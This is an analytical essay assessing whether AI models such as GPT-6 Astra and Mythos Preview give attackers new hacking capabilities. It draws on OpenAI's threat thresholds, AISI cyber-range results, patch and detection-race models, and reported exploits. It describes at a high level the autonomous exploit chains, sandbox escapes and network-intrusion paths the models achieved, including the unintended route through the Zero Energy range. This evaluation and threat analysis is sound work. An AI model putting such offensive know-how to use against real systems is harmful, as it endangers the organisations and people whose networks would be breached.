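The most direct evidence of how much people have missed comes from software they had already examined closely. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet). OpenAI's researchers also used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, rated high severity.

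People have worked on the Linux kernel since 1991, and many companies depend on its security, so it is hard to argue that human reviewers had already found nearly everything. But the number of flaws found doesn't show how hard each one was to find. Some may have gone unnoticed only because nobody had looked closely at that part of the code, and most could be new instances of familiar mistakes.

### OpenAI's two levels of danger

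OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for dangerous models, makes a version of this distinction. It sets two thresholds for abilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes, and the Critical threshold if it presents a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent.

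OpenAI rates a model High for hacking if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. At this level, OpenAI is concerned about a much larger volume of existing kinds of attack.

OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it could either develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI worries that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. It considers novel operations the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce.

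Only the condition about carrying out novel strategies requires the attack as a whole to be original. The zero-day condition is closer to a harder version of High, with better-defended targets and no human involvement. A model could meet it by finding hundreds of ordinary flaws that people would also have found, given the time. OpenAI also uses "new" loosely elsewhere in the framework. When deciding which dangers to track, it counts an outcome as "net new" if nobody could have achieved it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. That is reasonable for a company trying to prevent harm, but it means that a Critical rating doesn't necessarily show that a model has a new capability in the strict sense.

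OpenAI may change these conditions. On 18 August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it still used both conditions to assess GPT-6 Astra. It was apparently still applying the zero-day condition in November, since The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* defines GPT-6 Cyber's Critical rating by that condition.

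### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for hacking. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI said that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and turn them into working attacks without a human directing each stage. This description closely follows the zero-day condition. OpenAI did not say that Astra had devised a novel strategy.

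The main evidence came from long experiments on widely used software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser, some common research tools and the goal of breaking in, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours Astra had a working chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

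In the second experiment, Astra attacked the kernel of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, it found several previously unknown flaws and used one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but it didn't fully trust the result because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious, more recently published V8 flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and found and used two zero-days while attempting it.

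The outside tests were more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking ability, gave Astra 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, called Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI saw two, perhaps because the companies meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound, because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more capability.

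Together, these results are good evidence that Astra can do advanced work without expert direction, but weaker evidence that the work was beyond people. Human researchers also build browser exploit chains, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how long a skilled team would have needed for this one. Even the time saved is uncertain. If all 64 helpers ran throughout the 41 hours of the browser experiment, they did about 2,600 hours of work in total, more than a full-time employee does in a year.

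### Whether hacking is like chess

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the best reason to doubt that a smarter machine will always outperform people. They expect AI to have large effects, as electricity and the internet did, but they reject the view that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They argue that at some tasks, AI can't do much better than trained people with good tools. In slides on the same thesis, Narayanan distinguishes three reasons why people fall short: in chess they can't compute enough, in writing the limit is intrinsic to the task, and in medical research they lack knowledge. He concludes that most tasks aren't like chess.

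Hacking involves several tasks that don't all belong in the same place in this scheme. Finding flaws in a program that the attacker has a copy of is close to chess. The rules are exact, a test takes seconds or minutes, and people struggle mainly because there is too much to read and too many combinations to consider. Astra's browser experiment was of this kind.

Breaking into a particular organisation's live network is like medical research in that intelligence alone can't supply the necessary facts. The attacker has to find out which machines are there, how the staff have configured them and what the defenders are watching, and each attempt risks detection. A very capable AI system would still have an advantage in drawing conclusions from small clues, but the size of that advantage would depend on how many clues the network exposed.

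Hacking also differs from chess, where any improvement in skill can help a player beat an opponent. An attacker needs only one way in, so if a human team can find one, an AI system's ability to find a more brilliant one adds little. Superhuman skill would matter most once defenders had closed the easier routes. Schneier expected AI to help them do this, and thought it would favour defenders in the long run because they could fix software before releasing it. If he is right, the remaining attacks will increasingly be ones that people can't find, though there may be few of them.

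The two sides also differ on whether a human team's "good tools" include AI. In the test for new capability, the team has no AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest if it does, because people can then keep up by using the same technology. Both sides could be right about the same attack if people couldn't carry it out alone but could with a model. Even people working with a model may not keep up forever. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, notes that chess programs now beat the best players even when those players have the best tools.

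Sceptics can argue that people missed flaws in important software because finding them took expensive labour, and that enough skilled reviewers would have found them. They don't need to claim that people have already found most of the flaws, which would be unwise after the Linux results. Those who expect new capabilities have to show that some attacks rely on flaws that even enough skilled reviewers would have missed. AlphaGo's games and Astra's browser exploit don't establish that. A fair test would be to give several strong human teams the same browser and a year or more without AI, and see whether they found a way in.

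## The view that enough speed amounts to a new capability

On the third view, an attacker who becomes fast enough gains a new capability, even if he learns no new techniques. An attack that would fail if it were slower succeeds when it finishes before a fix or a response arrives. Giving human teams a year to break into a browser is therefore a fair test only if the browser stays the same for that year, but real targets usually change sooner.

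Schneier made a similar argument in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), an essay written with the security specialists Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron. They list four dimensions in which an AI agent might excel: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Scope seems to mean how much of an operation one agent can handle, from a criminal's order to make money to the finished crime, and sophistication is the skill of the attack itself. They argue that an agent needs to excel in only one dimension to be useful, though they expect agents eventually to excel in all four. They think defenders can no longer count on having time to patch a flaw after it becomes known, as they long have. They also suggest that attackers could research vulnerabilities during an operation instead of months ahead.

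Speed can be useful to an attacker without amounting to a new capability. Under the human-team test, it counts as one only if the attack fits into a window too short for any human team, however large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders will catch an intruder after six hours and that the attack takes one specialist 20 hours. If the work divides neatly, four specialists can finish in five hours, so an attacker can beat the defenders by hiring more people. If each step depends on the one before, a hundred specialists may still need close to 20 hours, and an AI system that takes three hours has done something that extra hiring couldn't achieve. It also matters whether the team can do some of the work before the window opens.

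### Tokens in place of people

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan argued that people should prepare for hacking to become an industrial process. He expects that the number of tokens a group can use over time, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit how many exploits it can write and how many networks it can enter.

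He based this on an experiment with agents running on the models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave them an unpublished flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, and asked for exploits in six scenarios with different protections and goals. The agents wrote more than 40 working exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most of the challenges took less than an hour, and a full run of 30 million tokens on Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

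In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a file to disk while one protection blocked return-oriented programming and another stopped the program from launching a command line. GPT-5.2 got round both by chaining seven function calls through the code a program runs as it exits. This took just over three hours and 50 million tokens, and cost about $50, or $150 including the other agents Heelan was running in parallel.

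Heelan hadn't seen that approach before, but he wouldn't be surprised if professional exploit writers knew it. To get past the protections, the agents used gaps that people also use. QuickJS is also far smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. The experiment is therefore good evidence that exploits have become cheap, but it does little to show that the agents can do what skilled people can't.

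Heelan's account of which tasks an agent can solve by using more tokens is more useful for the third view. The agent must be able to search for a solution without human help and check quickly and accurately whether it has found one. Exploit writing meets both conditions, and the attacker can do all of it on his own machine before he touches the victim's. Moving through a live network is different, because one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan said his experiments provided less information about such tasks.

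He suggested watching for an indirect sign, which is companies starting to sell agents that use general-purpose models to do site reliability engineering. Site reliability engineers keep large online services running and, like intruders, work on live systems where a single mistake, such as deleting the main database, can be final. Models that can do this job can probably do much of an intruder's work too.

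### The race against the fix

An attacker who works out a flaw from its published fix, as exploit_agent did, can use it against each victim only until that victim installs the fix. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much speed helps. Suppose that t days after publication the share of systems still without the fix is exp(−t/30), which halves about every 21 days. An exploit ready on day 20 will work on 51 per cent of systems, and one ready on day 1 will work on 97 per cent. Cutting the time further, from a day to a minute, adds only about 3 points.

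Attackers gain less from each further increase in speed because they already develop exploits much faster than defenders patch. They would gain more again if defenders sped up. In December 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours rather than days, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If the average system took 12 hours to patch, an exploit ready after an hour would work on 92 per cent of systems, one ready after a day on 14 per cent, and one ready after 20 days on almost none.

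Actual patching is much slower than that. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. They had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited by attackers, down from 38 per cent. Abbasi (2026) writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that his company, the security vendor Qualys, contributed more than a billion records of such repairs to the study.

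If patching followed the same kind of curve with a median of 43 days, an exploit ready on day 20 would work on 72 per cent of systems and one ready on day 1 on 98 per cent. The faster attacker would gain 26 percentage points, compared with 46 in the first example. Speed adds less when patching is slow, because a later exploit still works on most systems. The attack on Equifax succeeded even though it began 67 days after the flaw became public.

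Many attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Google tracks the average time to exploit, measured from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before the patch was released. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, similarly found that attackers exploited 42 per cent of vulnerabilities before public disclosure.

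Both sets of figures come from vendors and cover only exploited flaws, so they don't describe flaws in general. An average can also fall because attackers use more zero-days, without anyone getting quicker at turning patches into exploits. Google's average fell by 70 days, but 64 of those days had gone by 2024, before AI agents could do much of this work. So human attackers were already avoiding the race by preparing exploits before a patch came out.

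AI could still help an attacker who does depend on published fixes. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model the fixes for 18 flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and 21 in the core of Windows. Hive Security, a security blog, reports that the model produced working exploits for eight in each group. Even unlimited speed would not have given the model a working exploit for the other 23 flaws, more than half of the total.

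Scale also matters, because an attacker has to get the exploit to each victim. In the first invented example, suppose the exploit is ready on day 1 but the attacker needs 60 days, on average, to reach any particular machine. He will reach only about 32 per cent of machines before their owners patch them. If automation cuts that average to one day, he will reach 94 per cent, a far larger gain than he would get from writing the exploit a little faster.

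Defenders have a similar delivery problem. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) mathematically modelled several such contests at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's summary, 30 per cent more systems are exposed after 100 days in their patching model if people can write both exploits and patches instantly. Attackers can use an exploit as soon as it is written, but a patch doesn't protect a system until somebody installs it. Installing patches five times faster would cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about a quarter.

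### The race against detection

Once inside a network, an attacker has to reach his goal before the defenders detect and remove him. Suppose he makes r attempts an hour, each with a chance p of success, and the defenders detect intruders at a rate of L an hour. Successes then arrive at a rate of about rp an hour, and the chance that one comes before detection is about rp/(rp + L). If p is 1 per cent and L is 0.1, so that detection takes ten hours on average, the attacker succeeds 9 per cent of the time at one attempt an hour and 91 per cent of the time at a hundred attempts an hour.

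The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these invented cases show:

| Assumption | One attempt an hour | 100 attempts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, with detection after ten hours on average | 9% | 91% |
| Five such steps, one after another | 1 in 161,000 | 62% |
| No time limit, but each attempt has a 1% chance of exposing the attacker | 50% | 50% |
| Nine targets in ten are impossible, and p is 10% for the other | 5% | 10% |
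| The attack cannot work (p = 0) | 0% | 0% |

The five-step case is the best support for the third view. If an attacker has to win the race five times in a row, the overall chance of success is the product of the five chances, so a modest difference at each step becomes a very large one by the end. The slow attacker would almost never succeed, while the fast one would succeed more often than not using the same methods. Real attack chains often have more than five steps, though an intruder who fails at one step can sometimes find a way around it.

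In the third case, detection depends on what the attacker does rather than on how long he stays. A failed login to a closely watched account, for example, might set off an alarm at any time. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts an hour instead of one will then succeed or be caught a hundred times sooner, but he is no more likely to succeed first. This is close to Heelan's worry about live networks. Most networks probably present both kinds of risk, so speed would help only up to a point.

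In the fourth case, the average chance of success for each attempt is still 1 per cent, as in the first case, but attempts on the same target tend to fail together. They share a cause of failure, such as a skill that the model lacks or a flaw that the target doesn't have. Repeating the attempts faster doesn't remove that cause, so no amount of speed can take the success rate above 10 per cent. If every target were impossible, the rate would stay at zero.

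Attackers are getting faster, according to measurements of real intrusions. CrowdStrike reports that criminals' average breakout time, the time from first access to the first move to another machine, fell to 29 minutes in 2025. That was 65 per cent faster than the year before, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attackers began copying data out within four minutes. CrowdStrike links the change to AI, but its announcement doesn't separate AI's effect from other causes, and the company sells products for responding quickly to intrusions.

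In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) gives a different explanation for an even larger change. He runs Mandiant's consulting business, which is also a vendor. Criminals who break into networks often pass their access to another group, which carries out the damaging part of the attack. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group increasingly installing the second group's preferred tools during the break-in. Preparation and ordinary software can account for that. He adds that Google doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

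An attacker's speed matters only relative to how soon defenders notice the intrusion, and they are often slow. Mandiant put the median time from intrusion to detection at 14 days in 2025, up from 11. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardened simulated company network. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 15.4 hours, both well under 14 days. Nobody was responding to alerts in the simulation, and AISI said that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace any detection or security team" (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

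If detection happened at a constant rate, with Mandiant's median of 14 days, the slower model would have a 92 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed and the faster one 97 per cent. If defenders took ten hours on average, as in the invented example, those chances would fall to 1 per cent and 21 per cent. The extra speed would make little difference at a typical victim but a large one at a well-defended organisation. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which would give it a 59 per cent chance of finishing before those faster defenders noticed.

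### What a larger token budget buys

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI described a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. If every 2 million tokens gave an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the rate at 50 million would be 72 per cent. We would expect the slower rise if tasks vary widely in difficulty and repeated attempts at a hard task tend to all fail.

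AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens, could complete 80 per cent of tasks that would take an expert about 2 hours. Given 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that would take an expert about 14 hours. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions.

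A larger token budget doesn't in itself make an attack faster, since a longer run takes more time. AISI distinguishes using tokens in series, on a single run in which the model can explore and correct its mistakes, from using them in parallel, on several separate attempts. Parallel attempts save little time when each step needs the result of the last, and on a live network every extra attempt may also increase the risk of detection.

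Extra tokens help little where feedback is weak. On a set of health questions, for example, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. Attackers on a live network often get late or misleading feedback, so they may gain less from extra tokens than AISI's models did. Some tasks also stay out of reach at every budget testers have tried. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Mathur's report together show that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Such a sharp difference suggests that the older model lacked some ability that running it faster would not have supplied.

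Money limits attackers less than it did. The median cost of a successful run at Zero Energy was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. The lower figure would pay for about 40 minutes of a specialist's work at the $500,000 a year that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed. These figures cover use of the model but not finding a target, getting into a position to attack it or hiding the attacker's tracks.

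Some models are cheaper still. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the price of a 100-million-token attack on its simulated networks. The attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download and run. But V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. A low price per run doesn't help an attacker if every run stops at the same step, so Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. AISI found that this figure first falls as the budget grows and later rises, as models continue attempts that have already gone wrong.

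### Where people could not keep up

Programs such as NotPetya let attackers work at machine speed long before AI, and the human team in the test may use such programs too. But ordinary software can only carry out steps that somebody planned, and it stops or makes errors when something unexpected happens. A model can read what it finds on a machine and choose the next step within seconds. AI therefore speeds up the parts of an attack that used to wait for a person to decide what to do.

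A human team can often make up for slow thinking by being hard to notice. In the formula for the detection race, an attacker who makes one attempt an hour and is a hundred times harder to detect has the same 91 per cent chance of succeeding as one who makes a hundred attempts an hour. Spies already work this way. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days before detection in espionage cases, and close to 400 days for intruders using BRICKSTORM, a program that hides on network equipment that ordinary security tools don't monitor. Against a single target, speed makes a new kind of success possible only if the defenders would also catch patient intruders and the human team couldn't have prepared the difficult steps in advance.

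Patience helps less when an attacker wants to hit many targets before any of them can warn the others. Suppose someone wanted to break into 10,000 company networks in one weekend, and each needed the 20 hours of expert work that AISI estimates for The Last Ones. Those 200,000 hours would take 300 specialists about four months. Victims would raise the alarm long before then, and other organisations would start closing the same holes. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price for Zero Energy, 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million.

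A real campaign of that size would face difficulties that the arithmetic leaves out. It would use more than 700 billion tokens in two days, which an AI company would probably notice, and people would be monitoring many of the networks. The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, so a defender who learned to recognise one copy could help stop the rest. The largest AI-assisted campaigns on record were much smaller and attacked easier targets, such as the 1,200 websites hit in September 2026.

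A skilled team could carry out any one of the 10,000 break-ins, so whether the campaign is a new capability depends on whether it counts as 10,000 attacks or as one. If the aim were to steal from each company, it would make sense to count the break-ins separately, and AI would have contributed speed and scale. But an attack meant to shut down a country's hospitals on the same night would succeed only as a whole, and several hundred specialists with years to prepare might be unable to carry it out.

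## What controlled tests show about original attacks

Testers can give a model one simulated network and see whether it gets in, though they can't attack a country's hospitals as an experiment. They can also give the model a problem with no known solution, which comes closest to testing originality directly. Until late 2026, AISI had published results mainly for problems its own staff knew how to solve.

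### What AISI's time horizon measures

AISI summarises progress in hacking with a "time horizon", which is the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Testers run the model on tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the curve puts the model's chance of success at 1/(1 + t/8) on a task that takes an expert t hours. The model would then complete half of eight-hour tasks and 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is two hours.

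In April 2026 British ministers told businesses that AI's hacking ability was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every eight months earlier, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. At the faster rate, the 14-hour horizon that AISI measured with a large token budget would reach 112 hours in a year, or nearly three weeks of full-time work, compared with about 40 hours at the earlier rate.

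The horizon can't settle whether AI has a new capability, because it rates tasks by how long they take people. Testers can't place a task on that scale if no human team could complete it. The time also depends on what the expert already knows. A good specialist could reproduce Spectre fairly quickly from the published description, so the time needed to reproduce it is a poor measure of how hard it was to discover.

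A very long horizon would be indirect evidence. If the human-team test allows 300 specialists three years, its limit is about 1.8 million hours of work. Reaching that limit from 14 hours would take 17 doublings, or five years and eight months at the faster rate. Testers would run out of tasks they could time people on long before then.

Short security puzzles have the same limitation, because somebody wrote each one with a solution in mind. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program to recover a hidden piece of text. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, solved 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level challenges and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6 per cent.

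### Two networks with a planted way in

AISI also builds cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In The Last Ones, a simulated company network, the attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The network is small and weakly defended, and AISI deliberately left a route through it.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version saved later in the model's development succeeded in 6 of 10. Yellow reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, while gentic.news had earlier reported 2 of 10.

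With so few attempts, these differences don't mean much. Two equally good models, given ten attempts each, would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Even if the improvement from three to six was real, it could have come from making fewer mistakes, without any new skill. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that failed at 3.7 per cent of steps would finish 30 per cent of its runs, and one that failed at 1.6 per cent would finish 60 per cent.

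The later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done in any attempt. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

Both ranges test whether a model can keep a long attack going, remember what it has found and recover from errors. Earlier models couldn't do this reliably, so the results help in judging how much of a criminal's labour AI can replace. They provide little evidence about whether models can devise original attacks, because AISI already knew a way through each network and a model could succeed without finding a different one.

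### What Mythos Preview found in real software

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found large numbers of unknown flaws in real software, which has no planted route. Anthropic at first gave access only to a small group of organisations, mostly large software companies, so that they could fix their products before attackers had a similar model. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the Firefox browser, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. A similar effort with an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, had found 22 in version 148. The change of model probably doesn't account for all of the twelvefold difference, because Mozilla was examining different versions of the browser and may have searched harder the second time.

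A few of the findings that Anthropic described in detail show what the model was doing:

- In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine from a distance.
- In FFmpeg, a program that many other programs use to process video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without triggering the fault.
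- In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of a machine sharing files over a network. The exploit used return-oriented programming, split across several messages because the whole sequence wouldn't fit into one.
- In a web browser, it combined four flaws to escape the barriers between a web page and the rest of the computer.

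The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws are new instances, one of the three grades of novelty. Both came from mistakes in handling unusual input, which programmers have made for as long as they have used the languages involved. The FreeBSD flaw was also of an old type, in which a program copies more data into a piece of memory than fits there.

The FreeBSD and browser exploits more plausibly count as new combinations, the middle grade, because the model had to combine known methods to suit a particular target. But specialists who write exploits do this regularly, and return-oriented programming had been public since 2007. Unlike Spectre, none of these findings overturned an assumption about how computers work, so none is a new class of attack.

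Mozilla, which develops Firefox, took a similar view of the flaws found there, saying it had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. TechRadar reports that Richard Horne of the NCSC described such models as discovering and exploiting "existing vulnerabilities at scale". Other critics dismissed Anthropic's restricted release as a publicity stunt and recalled that OpenAI had once held back GPT-2, which turned out to be fairly harmless. Mozilla's results are good evidence against the charge of publicity, because a software company has little reason to invent hundreds of flaws in its own product, but the objection that the flaws were of familiar types remains.

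OpenBSD is the hardest of these cases for the critics, because its skilled developers have spent decades reading through the code for exactly this kind of mistake and still missed this one. But nobody knows how many hours they spent on that piece of code, and they had the whole operating system to look after. A team that spent a year on the network code alone might well have found the flaw.

### Zero Energy

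AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) reports that the two models found attack paths that AISI had not intentionally placed in the simulated network, the most difficult it had built.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has three parts, for ordinary business, network management and research. According to Help Net Security's account of AISI's technical report, each part is a separate "forest" in Active Directory, the Microsoft system many organisations use to manage accounts and permissions on Windows machines. In a well-configured network, an administrator of one forest has no automatic authority over another, so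 an intruder who takes over the business part still has to find a way into the research part.

The other protections would be familiar to a careful company. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, which keeps their passwords off ordinary machines. The network signed or encrypted internal traffic so an intruder could not simply alter or read it. Single sign-on put logins under central control, and endpoint protection software monitored individual machines for malicious activity.

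Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many hacking tools. The model could send traffic to the network but had no username or password for it. AISI told each model to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research part of the network, but not how to do it. Windows stores a hash, which is a scrambled form of the password, instead of the password itself. An attacker often doesn't need to unscramble the hash, because some Windows login methods accept it directly.

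GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, matching its successor's perfect record. Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one other run. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed every time, only in July.

| Simulated network | Planted route? | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
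| The Last Ones | Yes | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

To reach the goal, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours (the median) and 73.1 million tokens, while GPT-6 Astra needed nearly three times as long. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost an estimated $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so we can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent. For GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in all 11 of its runs, the lower bound is 76 per cent.

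However, all 23 successes were against the same network, Zero Energy. They are strong evidence that the models can reliably break into that network, but much weaker evidence that they can break into other hardened networks, which might lack whatever weakness the models used.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, Engadget reports, but two did the first time AISI used it. The prediction was about how fast models would improve, so its failure is not direct evidence of what people could do. AISI also said the findings support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for hacking, and Zero Energy resembles the part of OpenAI's definition of Critical about attacking hardened targets with only a general goal.

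### In what sense the research was original

According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI said the models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", which it had not seen models do before. This is a stronger claim than any AISI made about The Last Ones, and it is the main reason to think Zero Energy is evidence about new kinds of attack.

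The technical report's explanation, quoted by Help Net Security, mostly describes how the models went about their attacks. When a service resisted the usual attacks, they formed a hypothesis about how it might fail and designed an experiment to test it. They combined what they learned on different systems, built tools they lacked, and repaired ones that didn't work. They drew on knowledge of the messages that machines exchange, the inner workings of operating systems, and cryptography.

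Good human researchers work this way, and it takes more than running through a list of known attacks. But research can be original even if other people could have done it. A chemist who works out the structure of an unfamiliar compound has done original research, even if any good chemist could have worked it out from the same sample.

Help Net Security says the models devised new techniques. If so, some of their work would belong in the middle grade of novelty. To grade it with any confidence, a specialist would have to compare each technique with published papers, conference talks and existing tools. This is difficult because a model's training data may include an obscure method that the testers don't know. Heelan had the same difficulty in judging whether the seven-call QuickJS exploit was new.

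AISI ran the tests without internet access, which rules out the simplest explanation of the result, that the models found a ready-made attack online. The models could still remember what they had read in training, but they had to work out for themselves how it applied to this network. No account of the tests suggests that they discovered a new class of weakness comparable to Spectre.

### What the test conditions change

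AISI describes its results as a minimum because it thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve on them. But other features of the test made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company.

The most important was a mistake in the network's router. Help Net Security quotes AISI's explanation that the mistake let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. The models could use these to reach protected internal services, including the machines that control logins, without first breaking into the outer systems. AISI had intended the models to start outside, and concluded that they had in effect begun from "assumed compromise", as Mathur reports. Security testers use this term for a test that assumes an intruder has already got in.

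The mistake removed the first stage of the attack, so Zero Energy provides no good evidence that the models could have broken in from the internet. It removed less of the later work, since the models still had no login and still had to get from internal access to control of the research part. AISI's description of hypotheses and experiments seems to fit this later work best. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

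AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections known as virtualization-based security, because they didn't work well inside a simulated network. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps certain password hashes in a part of the machine that even a compromised operating system can't normally read. Leaving it on might have denied the models useful credentials along the way, but it wouldn't have directly protected the password hash they were trying to recover. Credential Guard protects the credentials of people logged in to a machine, but not the central database where Active Directory keeps the hashes of all its accounts, including the one the models were after.

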